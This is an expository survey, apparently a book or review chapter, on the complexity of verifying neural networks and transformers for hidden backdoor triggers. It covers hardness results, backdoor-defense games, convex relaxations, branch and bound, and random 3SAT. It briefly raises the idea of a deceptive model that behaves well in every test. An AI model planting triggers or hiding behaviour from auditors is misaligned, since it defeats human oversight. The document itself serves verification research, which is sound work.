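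Many existing tools perform *robustness checks*, which test whether any allowed change to an input alters the output. An auditor could use one to test a single candidate patch against all remaining inputs, but a 10-by-10 patch of black and white pixels has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions, too many to test one by one. No program can always settle whether a trigger exists with only polynomially many checks, even if it chooses each check based on earlier results, unless the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy collapse into Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>. This is because each check is a coNP question, and a program that uses such checks can reverse its final answer without any more of them, so Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> would be closed under swapping "yes" and "no". Wurm applies this result to a procedure by Pham and Sun that searches over candidate triggers and verifies them, concluding that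 a small number of verification calls cannot replace the search.

Wurm also considers uncertain weights, for instance when an attacker or a hardware fault can flip bits in memory. The question becomes whether any weights within given ranges lead to a bad output. Two units in a row with unknown weights w₁ and w₂ turn an input x into w₁w₂x, which multiplies the unknowns together. The problem becomes complete for the class ∃ℝ, whose standard problem is whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That class contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even for networks with no ReLU units, where every unit simply outputs its weighted sum. With fixed weights, all previously studied verification problems are easy for such networks.

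### Finite precision and strings of any length

The theorems about real inputs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in a limited number of bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the trigger question remains NP-complete for networks whose weights have finite precision. Membership in NP is easier to prove than for exact arithmetic, because every input has a limited number of digits, so an input that triggers the behavior is itself a short proof. The 3SAT reduction also still works, since its weights need only the values 0, ½ and 1 and the sums need about log n bits for a formula with n clauses.

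An earlier paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), proved verification PSPACE-hard, which seemed to show that finite precision makes the problem harder. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Alsmann and colleagues trace the increase in difficulty to two features of that paper's setting. It describes the bad outputs by conditions on individual bits, and it gives the bit count as a separate number alongside an exact network. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but it allows inputs a million bits long, which are far too long to count as short proofs.

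In that setting, Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. Unless both features are present together, the problem stays NP-complete. A deployed network that already runs on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers is therefore in the NP-complete case. Rounding still matters, because a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic may fail for the rounded network that actually runs.

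A short description has the same effect when a computation is repeated. Bournez and colleagues consider a fixed block of width 4 that feeds its output back into itself, and ask whether some starting point leads to a bad state within a given number of steps. If the limit is written in *unary*, as a row of tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in *binary*, with ordinary digits, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, which is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs and checking times. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, because the block can simulate any computer program.

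For language models, the corresponding quantity is the length of the prompt. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that read a string and accept or reject it. These encoders are a form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The trigger question is whether the encoder accepts any string. When strings can be of any length, the paper proves that this question is undecidable for encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and number their positions without limit. This is because a long enough string can spell out an entire computation, and the encoder only has to check that each step follows from the previous one. Whether any string passes then depends on whether the computation ever ends, which no program can always determine. The result holds even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the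 logarithm of the string's length.

A limit on the input's length makes the question decidable, since a program can in principle try every string within the limit. The difficulty again depends on how one writes the limit. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if the limit is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary. Unary is the more sensible measure for a deployed model, because an auditor has to be able to run the model on a prompt that fills its context window, the longest text it can process at once. With a unary limit, a triggering prompt is a short proof that the behavior can be triggered, as it was for Feng and Stiller's models with a judge.

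Fixed precision also makes the question decidable even with no limit on input length. An encoder with finitely many possible values cannot give every position a different number, so the numbers eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if they repeat in a regular cycle, as in common designs. For arbitrary position numbering, they prove it NEXPTIME-hard. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method without any unproven assumption.

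Later work found even longer triggering strings in a simpler kind of transformer. In Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, each attention step selects exactly one position, and the transformer knows only which positions come before or after others. The paper's basic example is a transformer that accepts only strings containing a complete count in binary, such as

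0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#.

At each # sign, the transformer checks that the counter has gone up by one since the previous #. With 4 bits, the shortest accepted string has 16 blocks, and with n bits it has 2<sup>n</sup>. If such rows are stacked and each row is checked against the one before, a transformer of size polynomial in n can have a shortest accepted string of at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup>.

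Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the trigger question for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest questions a program can answer with exponential memory. They also report a 2026 proof that the question is undecidable for ordinary softmax attention without position numbers when precision is finite but has no fixed limit. The enormous triggers involved can't fit in any context window, so they don't make a deployed model harder to audit. It is also unclear whether training ever produces transformers with such large counters, and the evidence Bergsträßer and colleagues cite is mixed.

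### Recognizing a trigger at run time

An auditor may only need to check whether each input is a trigger when it arrives, rather than search all inputs in advance. Running the network shows her the output, but that doesn't help if she can't tell from the output alone that something is wrong, for example when the network approves a loan it should have refused.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this question as a game. An attacker starts with a yes-or-no function f. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution of ordinary inputs, and the attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class that gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The two functions may differ on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives f* and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger or an ordinary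 one.

The random choice of trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger could let f answer "yes" on that input and "no" everywhere else, then replace f with a function that always answers "no". The replacement contains no trace of the trigger, so the defender could not recognize the trigger. If the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, he can't prepare such an exception.

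A defender can win if the class of functions is easy to learn from examples. She draws random inputs, labels them with f*, and learns a new function from the labels. With 1,000 examples and ε equal to one in a million, the chance that any example falls where f and f* differ is at most 0.1 percent. The learned function therefore almost always depends only on f, and on a random trigger it will usually give f's answer. She raises an alarm if the learned function disagrees with f* on the input she is checking. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class that can be learned efficiently in this way also has an efficient defense. With unlimited computing time, she can defend any class with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way), provided ε is small compared with one over that dimension.

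Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Christiano and colleagues show that decision trees of polynomial size have an efficient defense when inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees. Few random inputs reach the end of a long branch, so an attacker who wants to change the answer on a typical trigger but on few other inputs has to put the trigger on a long branch. The defender can therefore flag inputs that end up on one.

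Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is provably no efficient defense for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Neural networks of polynomial size can simulate these circuits, so no efficient defense works for all such neural networks either. The defender's task is still easier than deciding whether any input triggers the behavior, because she judges only one input at a time and may make occasional mistakes.

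The table lists the main results, with n for the number of units per layer and d for the number of inputs.

| Question | Model class | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a triggering input? | One hidden ReLU layer, fixed d | Polynomial, about n<sup>d</sup> linear programs | Froese and colleagues |
| Is there a triggering input? | ReLU, width 1, one input | Polynomial | Bournez and colleagues |
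| Is there a triggering input? | ReLU, width 4, one input | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Does a starting point lead to a bad state? | Repeated ReLU block, width 4 | NP-complete (unary step limit), NEXPTIME-complete (binary), undecidable (no limit) | Bournez and colleagues |
| Is there a universal trigger from a finite alphabet? | ReLU | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | Wurm |
| Do any weights in given ranges give a bad output? | Units that pass on their sums | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
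| Is there a triggering input? | ReLU, weights already in finite precision | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Is there a triggering input, with conditions on bits? | ReLU, fixed-point, number of bits supplied separately | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Is there a triggering string up to a given length? | Transformer encoders | NP-complete (unary limit), NEXPTIME-complete (binary) | Sälzer and colleagues |
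| Is there a triggering string of any length? | Transformer encoders, exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Is there a triggering string of any length? | Transformers that attend to one position at a time | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Is this input the randomly chosen trigger? | Efficiently learnable classes; decision trees on uniform inputs | Efficient defense exists | Christiano and colleagues |
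| Is this input the randomly chosen trigger? | All polynomial-size circuits | No efficient defense, under cryptographic assumptions | Christiano and colleagues |

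## Whether accepting an approximate answer removes the difficulty

The 3SAT reduction relies on an exact threshold, but few auditors need that much precision. Suppose an auditor will accept an estimate of the largest output over the allowed inputs that is off by a few percent. She could then tell whether the largest output is well above or well below her threshold, though she couldn't decide cases close to it.

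### Formulas that fail by a wide margin

To prove that estimation is hard, we need satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that differ widely in how many clauses can be satisfied at once. An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of them, and we could hardly use an estimate to distinguish it from a satisfiable formula. *Gap hardness* means that a problem stays NP-hard even when every instance falls into one of two well-separated cases.

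Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3SAT formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses, even when any answer is allowed for formulas in between. The theorem holds with any fraction above 7/8 in place of 9/10. The fraction can't be lower than 7/8, because a random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so every formula has an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of its clauses.

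The margin originally comes from the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which states that a program can quickly turn any formula into a list of tests, each reading only a fixed number of bits of a proposed proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test; otherwise, every proof fails at least half of them. The program can then rewrite each test as a small group of clauses, so that at least a fixed share of the clauses fails whenever the original formula is unsatisfiable.

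### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, carries this margin over to a network with one hidden layer. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The literal "xᵢ" has the value xᵢ, and "not xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. A clause whose literals have the values a, b and c adds this to the output:

⅔ [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

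Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and k of a clause's three literals are true. The bracket then contributes k/3. If k is at least 1, the last unit subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the clause contributes ⅓. If k is 0, every unit is off and the clause contributes nothing. An assignment that leaves u of the m clauses unsatisfied therefore gives an output of (m − u)/3.

Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't do better. Take any input and round each coordinate to 0 or 1, with ½ going up. If a clause is false after rounding, its literals all had values of at most ½ before, so the units in the bracket were off and the clause contributed 0 or less. If a clause is true after rounding, it now contributes ⅓, and it can't have contributed more before. This is because ⅔ ReLU(a − ½) is never more than a/3, so the bracket contributes at most the average of a, b and c, and the last unit subtracts whatever part of that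 average exceeds ⅓. Rounding thus never lowers the output, and

largest output = (m − u)/3,

where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment fails. The formula with all eight clauses on three variables has m = 8 and u = 1, so its network reaches at most 7/3.

Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 units, and an exact optimizer's results matched it to about 14 decimal places. The work is a technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial help from language models in exploring the proofs and drafting the text. The identity is short enough to check by hand.

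If a formula is satisfiable, u = 0 and the largest output is m/3. If no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses, u is at least m/10 and the largest output is at most 0.9m/3. With 1,000 clauses, the largest output is 333.3 in the first case and at most 300 in the second. An estimate within 5 percent of the truth would be at least 316.6 in the first case and at most 315 in the second, so it would tell the two cases apart. By Håstad's theorem, telling them apart is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that estimated the largest output to within 5 percent for every ReLU network would imply that P equals NP.

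Cruder estimates are easy for this family of networks, since a random assignment already comes within a factor of 7/8 on average. For networks in general, Froese and colleagues show that approximating the largest output within *any* multiplicative factor is hard. One can see why by subtracting 0.3m from the output of Soltanalian's network, which makes the largest output m/30 in the satisfiable case and at most 0 in the other. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of 1,000 would have the right sign, so it would separate the cases. Froese and colleagues add that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for such an approximation must grow with the number of inputs about as fast as the time needed to list all the regions.

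This stronger result depends on where zero lies. An auditor whose scores run from −300 to 300 may not care whether the largest is 0.001 or 1, although the ratio is 1,000. A fairer measure compares the error with the whole range of scores. The outputs of Soltanalian's network lie between −m/6 and m/3, a range of m/2, and the gap between the two cases is m/30. An estimate with an error of at most 3 percent of the range would separate them, so guaranteeing one is NP-hard. The problem is also hard for narrow networks. For networks of width 4 with a single input, Bournez and colleagues prove that estimating the smallest output is NP-hard within a fixed error that comes from the same kind of gap. Flipping the sign of the output gives the same result for the largest output.

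### The distance to the nearest bad input

An earlier theorem limits estimates of the distance from a given input to the nearest input that changes the network's answer, rather than estimates of the largest output. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measure this distance by summing the absolute changes to all the coordinates. They prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method approximates it within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network, where n is the number of units and o(1) is a term that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

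The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. Suppose the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The first and third sets cover everything, and no single set does. The network has one input per set, and in the simplest version each input is 0 or 1. Its output is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs are 1 cover all the elements. The distance from the all-zeros input to the nearest input with a positive output is therefore the size of the smallest cover, which is 2 here. Set cover is known to be hard to approximate within a logarithmic factor, so this distance is too.

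The theorem doesn't apply to the size of the largest output, because a triggering input can be very close to a given photograph and barely pass the threshold, or be far away and pass it by a large margin. For the same reason, Soltanalian's gap doesn't limit estimates of a distance.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the error will be small on every network, but a method can still estimate the distance well on many of them. Weng and colleagues also built a fast method that computes a distance within which no input changes the answer. On small networks for which Reluplex could find the exact distance, their method returned a third to a half of that distance and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

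### Answering "safe" or "unknown"

Most fast verification methods have no guaranteed limit on their error. An *incomplete verifier* computes an upper bound on the network's largest output. If the bound is below the threshold, the verifier correctly reports "safe". Otherwise it reports "unknown", because the network's largest output might reach the threshold or the bound might be too loose.

The simplest way to get an upper bound is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Take

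N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Both units output values between 0 and 1, so adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 2. But N(x) equals |x|, whose maximum is 1. The verifier reports "safe" for a threshold of 2.5 but "unknown" for a threshold of 1.5, even though the network is safe at both thresholds.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though they can never both be on. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the first outputs at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed. The upper bound is 1 in both halves, which is exact, so the verifier can now report "safe" for a threshold of 1.5.

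A verifier can also keep track of how each unit's output depends on its input. When z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) stays inside the triangle given by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ ½(z + 1).

Replacing each unit with such a triangle is a *linear relaxation*. It turns the search for the largest output into a linear program, but also allows some combinations of values that the real network never produces. In the example, the two upper edges are ½(x + 1) and ½(1 − x). They add up to 1, so this relaxation needs no splitting.

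The verifier does worse on the 3SAT network. We can restrict the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 without excluding any triggering input. At x = 0, the relaxation allows both middle units in a variable's group to output ½, so the group can contribute 1, although its real value there is 0. When every input is 0, all the groups can contribute 1 while all the clause units are off, so the relaxed maximum is n for every formula with n variables, satisfiable or not. The verifier therefore always reports "safe" correctly for a threshold of n + 1, but always reports "unknown" for a threshold of n, where the answer depends on the formula.

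### How tight a relaxation can be

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much verifiers could gain from better relaxations that relax one unit at a time. They spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the best relaxation of this kind exactly, on networks that classify small images. The exact solutions did little to close the large gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could find.

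The maximum of two numbers shows what goes wrong. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, a network can compute it as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), so it bounds the output by ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum output is 1. A different network for the same function wouldn't help. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) report in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proved the triangle relaxation inexact for every ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂).

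The triangle uses only the difference x₁ − x₂. If a relaxation keeps the two inputs separate, it can add the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because x₁ is at most 1, and the bound on the output drops to exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used tighter inequalities for single units to prove substantially more networks safe than any method limited to triangles could. It also notes that the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier to compute than the answer to the original question. This is expected because the tightest relaxation has the same largest output as the network.

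Mao and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose a relaxation treats all the units in a layer jointly and as precisely as it can, then passes the result on to the next layer. What it passes on is a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In their example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. Any convex region that contains the first two pairs also contains the third. Now let the rest of the network compute the score

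2 − |u₁ − 1| − |u₂ − 1|

from the pair (u₁, u₂). On the pairs that the first layer can really produce, the score is at most 1, but at (1, 1) it is 2. The relaxation can't exclude (1, 1), so its upper bound is at least 2, and with a threshold of 1.5 it returns "unknown". Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

A relaxation that covers several layers at once would detect this. But adding enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged can separate the two halves until the relaxation no longer spans both. Mao and colleagues show that this defeats any relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99 percent of them. Unlike NP-hardness, this limit holds whether or not P equals NP, and giving the relaxation more computing time doesn't remove it.

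### Splitting into cases

Splitting does remove it. *Branch and bound* combines a relaxation with the kind of split that worked at x = 0:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output over all allowed inputs. If it is below the threshold, report "safe".
2. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If one reaches the threshold, report it as a triggering input.
3. If none does, split on a unit that is on for some of the allowed inputs and off for others, as Reluplex does, and treat each case in the same way.

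Every split fixes one more unit. Once all units are fixed, the linear program gives the exact maximum, so the procedure is a complete verifier. Its worst case is exponential, with up to 2<sup>k</sup> cases if k units can switch within the allowed inputs.

The network for the eight-clause formula shows how the cases multiply. Its true maximum is 2, but the relaxation gives a bound of 3. If the verifier splits on the sign of x₁, the relaxation still allows x₂ and x₃ to be 0 with a full contribution from their groups, so the bound remains 3 in each half. Splitting on x₂ as well gives four cases, and the bound is still 3 in all of them. The bound falls to 2 only when the verifier has fixed all three signs, and it does so in each of the eight cases.

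A more precise relaxation can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than one that treats each unit separately, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to compute, and the worst-case running time remains exponential unless someone finds a much faster method for NP-complete problems.

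An auditor can also stop branch and bound early. At any moment, the highest upper bound among all cases, finished or not, is an upper bound on the network's largest output, and the highest output seen so far is a lower bound. If the two are 1.2 and 1.1, she has proven what this network's largest output is to within 0.1. She can't know beforehand how long it will take to bring the two bounds that close.

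### Guarantees around one input

Many published guarantees are *local*, meaning that no input within a small distance of one given input changes the network's answer. A *global* guarantee covers every input the system might receive. Formally, both are answers to a trigger question, and they differ only in the choice of the input set X.

Local guarantees are often easier to obtain in practice, because few units switch between on and off within a small neighborhood. In the example with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), if x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so even interval bounds are exact. In the worst case, however, the problem stays coNP-hard even when the allowed inputs form a small ball.

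*Randomized smoothing* gives local guarantees for a classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Moving the input slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large majority stays in the majority. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a class that wins 99 percent of the votes keeps its majority for every input within a Euclidean distance of about 0.58. The method scales well because it only has to run the network, not analyze its weights. But the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability because the auditor estimates the 99 percent from a sample.

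No practical number of local guarantees adds up to a global one. Suppose the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, and each guarantee allows every pixel to change by up to 0.05. Each guarantee then covers a cube with sides of length 0.1, and covering all possible images takes 10<sup>784</sup> cubes. Guarantees for every photograph in a test set would leave almost all of this space unchecked. A sticker that changes a few pixels from black to white moves the image outside the cube around the original photograph. Likewise, a hidden trigger in a language model may be a string unlike any prompt an auditor tested.

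For the trigger question, the auditor needs bounds that hold over all of X. When an incomplete verifier reports "safe" for that set, she has a proof, and the hardness theorems don't weaken it. When it reports "unknown", either the bound was too loose or a triggering input exists. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time incomplete verifier must return "unknown" for some safe networks. The theorems don't identify those networks, so she has to run the verifier to find out whether it can prove hers safe.

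## What worst-case hardness implies about a typical network

The skeptical argument moves from its third step, that no efficient method works on every network, to a fourth step about the one trained model the auditor is examining. Even if P and NP differ, different efficient methods can fail on different networks, and none of them has to fail on the auditor's model.

Complexity theory can't classify a single network as hard, because either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer immediately, although nobody may know which. A claim that trained networks are hard to check therefore has to be about a large collection of networks and include how often a method may fail on them.

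### Three kinds of hardness

A problem is hard *in the worst case* if no efficient method answers correctly on every instance. It is hard *on average* over a given distribution if no efficient method answers correctly on most instances drawn from it. *Smoothed* hardness combines the two. An adversary picks an instance, and random noise then changes it slightly. The problem is hard in this sense if, for every method, the adversary can pick an instance on which the method is inefficient on average over the noise.

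An artificial problem shows that worst-case hardness and typical hardness are different. The input is a list of numbers, each with 20 binary digits after the point. If all the numbers are whole, the list encodes a 3SAT formula, and the question is whether the formula is satisfiable. If any number isn't whole, the answer is "no".

This problem is hard in the worst case because it contains 3SAT. But if we draw the digits at random, each number is whole with a probability of about one in a million, so a program that always prints "no" is almost always right. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't imply average-case hardness. The problem becomes hard on average if we draw only lists of whole numbers that encode formulas from a distribution that is hard on average. But if we then add a little noise to each number, the numbers are almost never all whole, and "no" is almost always right again. So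 average-case hardness doesn't imply smoothed hardness either.

The artificial problem is easy on random lists for a trivial reason, but whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness is a serious open question. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that at least one problem in NP is hard on average, even if we may choose any distribution that a fast program can sample from.

Worst-case theorems also describe how running time grows, not how long any particular computation takes. In October 2026, OpenAI posted a preprint that claims to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which some of the results about networks with few inputs assume. The claim was under independent review when Dias and Lima (2026) worked out its practical consequences in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The claimed method still takes longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't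 affect any result that assumes only P ≠ NP. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof's guaranteed running time is worse than trying every assignment unless the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. So even if the hypothesis is false, formulas small enough to fit in a computer may be no easier to solve.

### The impossibility claims of 2025 and 2026

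Agarwal and Yao draw the strongest conclusions from worst-case hardness. Agarwal describes two barriers to certifying a network, NP-hardness and the limit on what any finite set of tests can establish, and argues that neither is "a limitation of current technique that will eventually be engineered away".

The second barrier applies only to verifiers that rely on queries. Agarwal claims that it would remain even if P equaled NP, but in that case a verifier that reads the weights could decide the trigger question for every ReLU network in polynomial time. An auditor who has the weights therefore faces only the first barrier, which is a worst-case result.

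Agarwal also tests a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic certified this for squares covering up to 49 percent of the region, but failed for squares covering 64 percent or more. Agarwal takes the failure as an instance of the gap that the second theorem predicts. But a layer of 32 units with two inputs has at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 linear regions, so an auditor can settle the question exactly by solving one small linear program per region. NP-hardness therefore does not explain the failure, whether the bounds were loose or the network really does fall below 0.5 somewhere.

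Yao proves hardness by turning a formula with m variables into a policy that reads m bits and acts unsafely exactly when those bits make the formula false. Deciding whether the policy is safe therefore means deciding whether the formula is true under every assignment, which is coNP-complete. One unsafe input among 2<sup>m</sup> gives an error rate of 2<sup>−m</sup>, so the theorem also covers auditors who tolerate an error rate below that. Yao argues that the tolerances society demands in fields such as aviation, around 10<sup>−9</sup>, fall within this intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

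The theorem covers only tolerances below 2<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the number of bits the policy reads. A tolerance of 10<sup>−9</sup> is below that limit only if m is at most 29, and a policy that reads 29 bits has about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For m = 1,000, the tolerance must be below about 10<sup>−301</sup>. An auditor who runs such a policy on three billion random inputs and sees no failure can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate on such inputs is below 10<sup>−9</sup>.

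Another of Yao's theorems would apply directly to typical networks, but it is false. It states that the weight settings of robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, which would mean that randomly chosen weights are never robustly safe. A network with one weight is a counterexample. Let N(x) = ReLU(wx), where the allowed inputs are between 0 and 1 and an output of 2 or more is bad. When w = 1, the nearest bad input is x = 2, at a distance of 1 from the allowed inputs. When w = 1.1, the distance is still about 0.82. Every weight between 1 and 1.1 is therefore robustly safe for any margin below 0.8, and that interval has positive measure. Yao's proof shows that a small change to the weights can bring the nearest bad input closer, but it wrongly assumes that this always violates the required margin, even when the distance starts well above it.

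Yao anticipates the objection that the problem is hard only in the worst case. Programmers use the sorting algorithm Quicksort without worry because it is fast on nearly all lists, though slow on some. Yao argues that advanced AI should not be trusted in the same way, because a capable system will seek out edge cases, a single failure could be catastrophic, and a deceptive model could behave well in every test.

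These are good reasons to demand safety on every *input*, but the hardness theorem is about the worst case over *networks*. An auditor can insist on a guarantee that covers every input to her model, and the model may still be easy to check, as ReLU(wx) is. To apply the theorem to her model, Yao would have to argue that training tends to produce weights that are hard to check, or that a model could steer its own training toward such weights, and none of these reasons shows either.

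### Random formulas

Typical networks may still be hard to check, despite the gap in the argument. Random instances of some NP-complete problems appear to be hard, and 3SAT is the best-studied example. In a random 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability ½.

Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

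2<sup>n</sup> × (7/8)<sup>m</sup>.

With six clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is about 0.898<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 variables this is about 10<sup>−47</sup>, and the probability that the formula is satisfiable is at most the same number. Almost every such formula is therefore unsatisfiable.

Almost every random formula with few clauses per variable is satisfiable. As the number of clauses per variable grows, formulas abruptly become almost always unsatisfiable. For clauses of length three, this happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable, according to numerical work. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains a recent proof that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. Carenini proved this first, and an OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards.

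Solutions can be hard to find even where they almost surely exist. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) summarizes what is known when each clause has k literals and k is large. Solutions exist up to about 2<sup>k</sup> ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best known efficient method finds them only up to about 2<sup>k</sup> (ln k)/k, and the ratio between these densities grows with k. The paper also proves that a broad class of algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the formula fails somewhat above the lower of these densities.

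The unsatisfiable case is closer to the auditor's problem. *How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) defines a *refutation algorithm* as one that answers either "unsatisfiable" or "fail", is never wrong when it answers "unsatisfiable", and fails on only a small share of random formulas. An incomplete verifier that succeeds on most networks from some distribution would be the same kind of program, with "safe" in place of "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" in place of "fail".

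Refutation is easy when the number of clauses is very large. If there are cn² clauses, setting x₁ to true leaves about 1.5cn of them with two literals, because each clause that contains "not x₁" loses that literal. Formulas with two literals per clause are easy to decide, and random ones are almost surely unsatisfiable once they have more than one clause per variable. So if c is above 2/3, a fast program can show that x₁ can't be true and, in the same way, that it can't be false, which refutes the formula. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* gives the same bound of 2/3.

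Better methods need only about n<sup>1.5</sup> clauses. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes one that converts the formula into a graph in which a satisfying assignment would correspond to a large set of points with no edges between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph give an upper limit on the size of such a set. A program can compute this limit quickly, and for most random formulas with enough clauses, it is smaller than the size a satisfying assignment would require.

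No known efficient method works with substantially fewer clauses. Allen and colleagues called improving on n<sup>1.5</sup> a major open problem. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed in 2006 that short proofs exist for most formulas with about n<sup>1.4</sup> clauses, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The table gives rough figures for a million variables, ignoring constant factors in the second and third boundaries.

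| Number of clauses | Typical formula | Proving that it has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.26 million | Satisfiable | Impossible |
| 4.26 million to 250 million | Unsatisfiable | Short proofs may not exist |
| 250 million to 1 billion | Unsatisfiable | Short proofs exist, but no known efficient method finds them |
| 1 billion to 670 billion | Unsatisfiable | Efficient methods use eigenvalues |
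| Above 670 billion | Unsatisfiable | Fixing one variable is enough |

Part of this difficulty is proven without any assumption about P and NP. Most programs that solve 3SAT split the problem into cases, and when a formula is unsatisfiable, the steps they take form a proof in a system called resolution. Allen and colleagues cite a theorem by Chvátal and Szemerédi that, for a random formula with a large constant number of clauses per variable, every resolution proof is almost surely exponentially long. Such programs therefore take exponential time on nearly all of these formulas.

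The evidence about other methods is weaker. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) reviews a matching lower bound for sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family of relaxations, on the closely related problem k-XOR, and notes that the bound doesn't cover all polynomial-time algorithms. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) reports a conjecture that no efficient refutation method works below the known density if it must also prove that no assignment does much better than a random one. Some methods do work below that density in less than exponential time.

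Feige turned the apparent difficulty into a hypothesis in 2002. Under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can prove, for most random 3SAT formulas with a large constant number of clauses per variable, that every assignment leaves at least some fixed share of the clauses unsatisfied. If this is true, 3SAT is hard on average as well as in the worst case.

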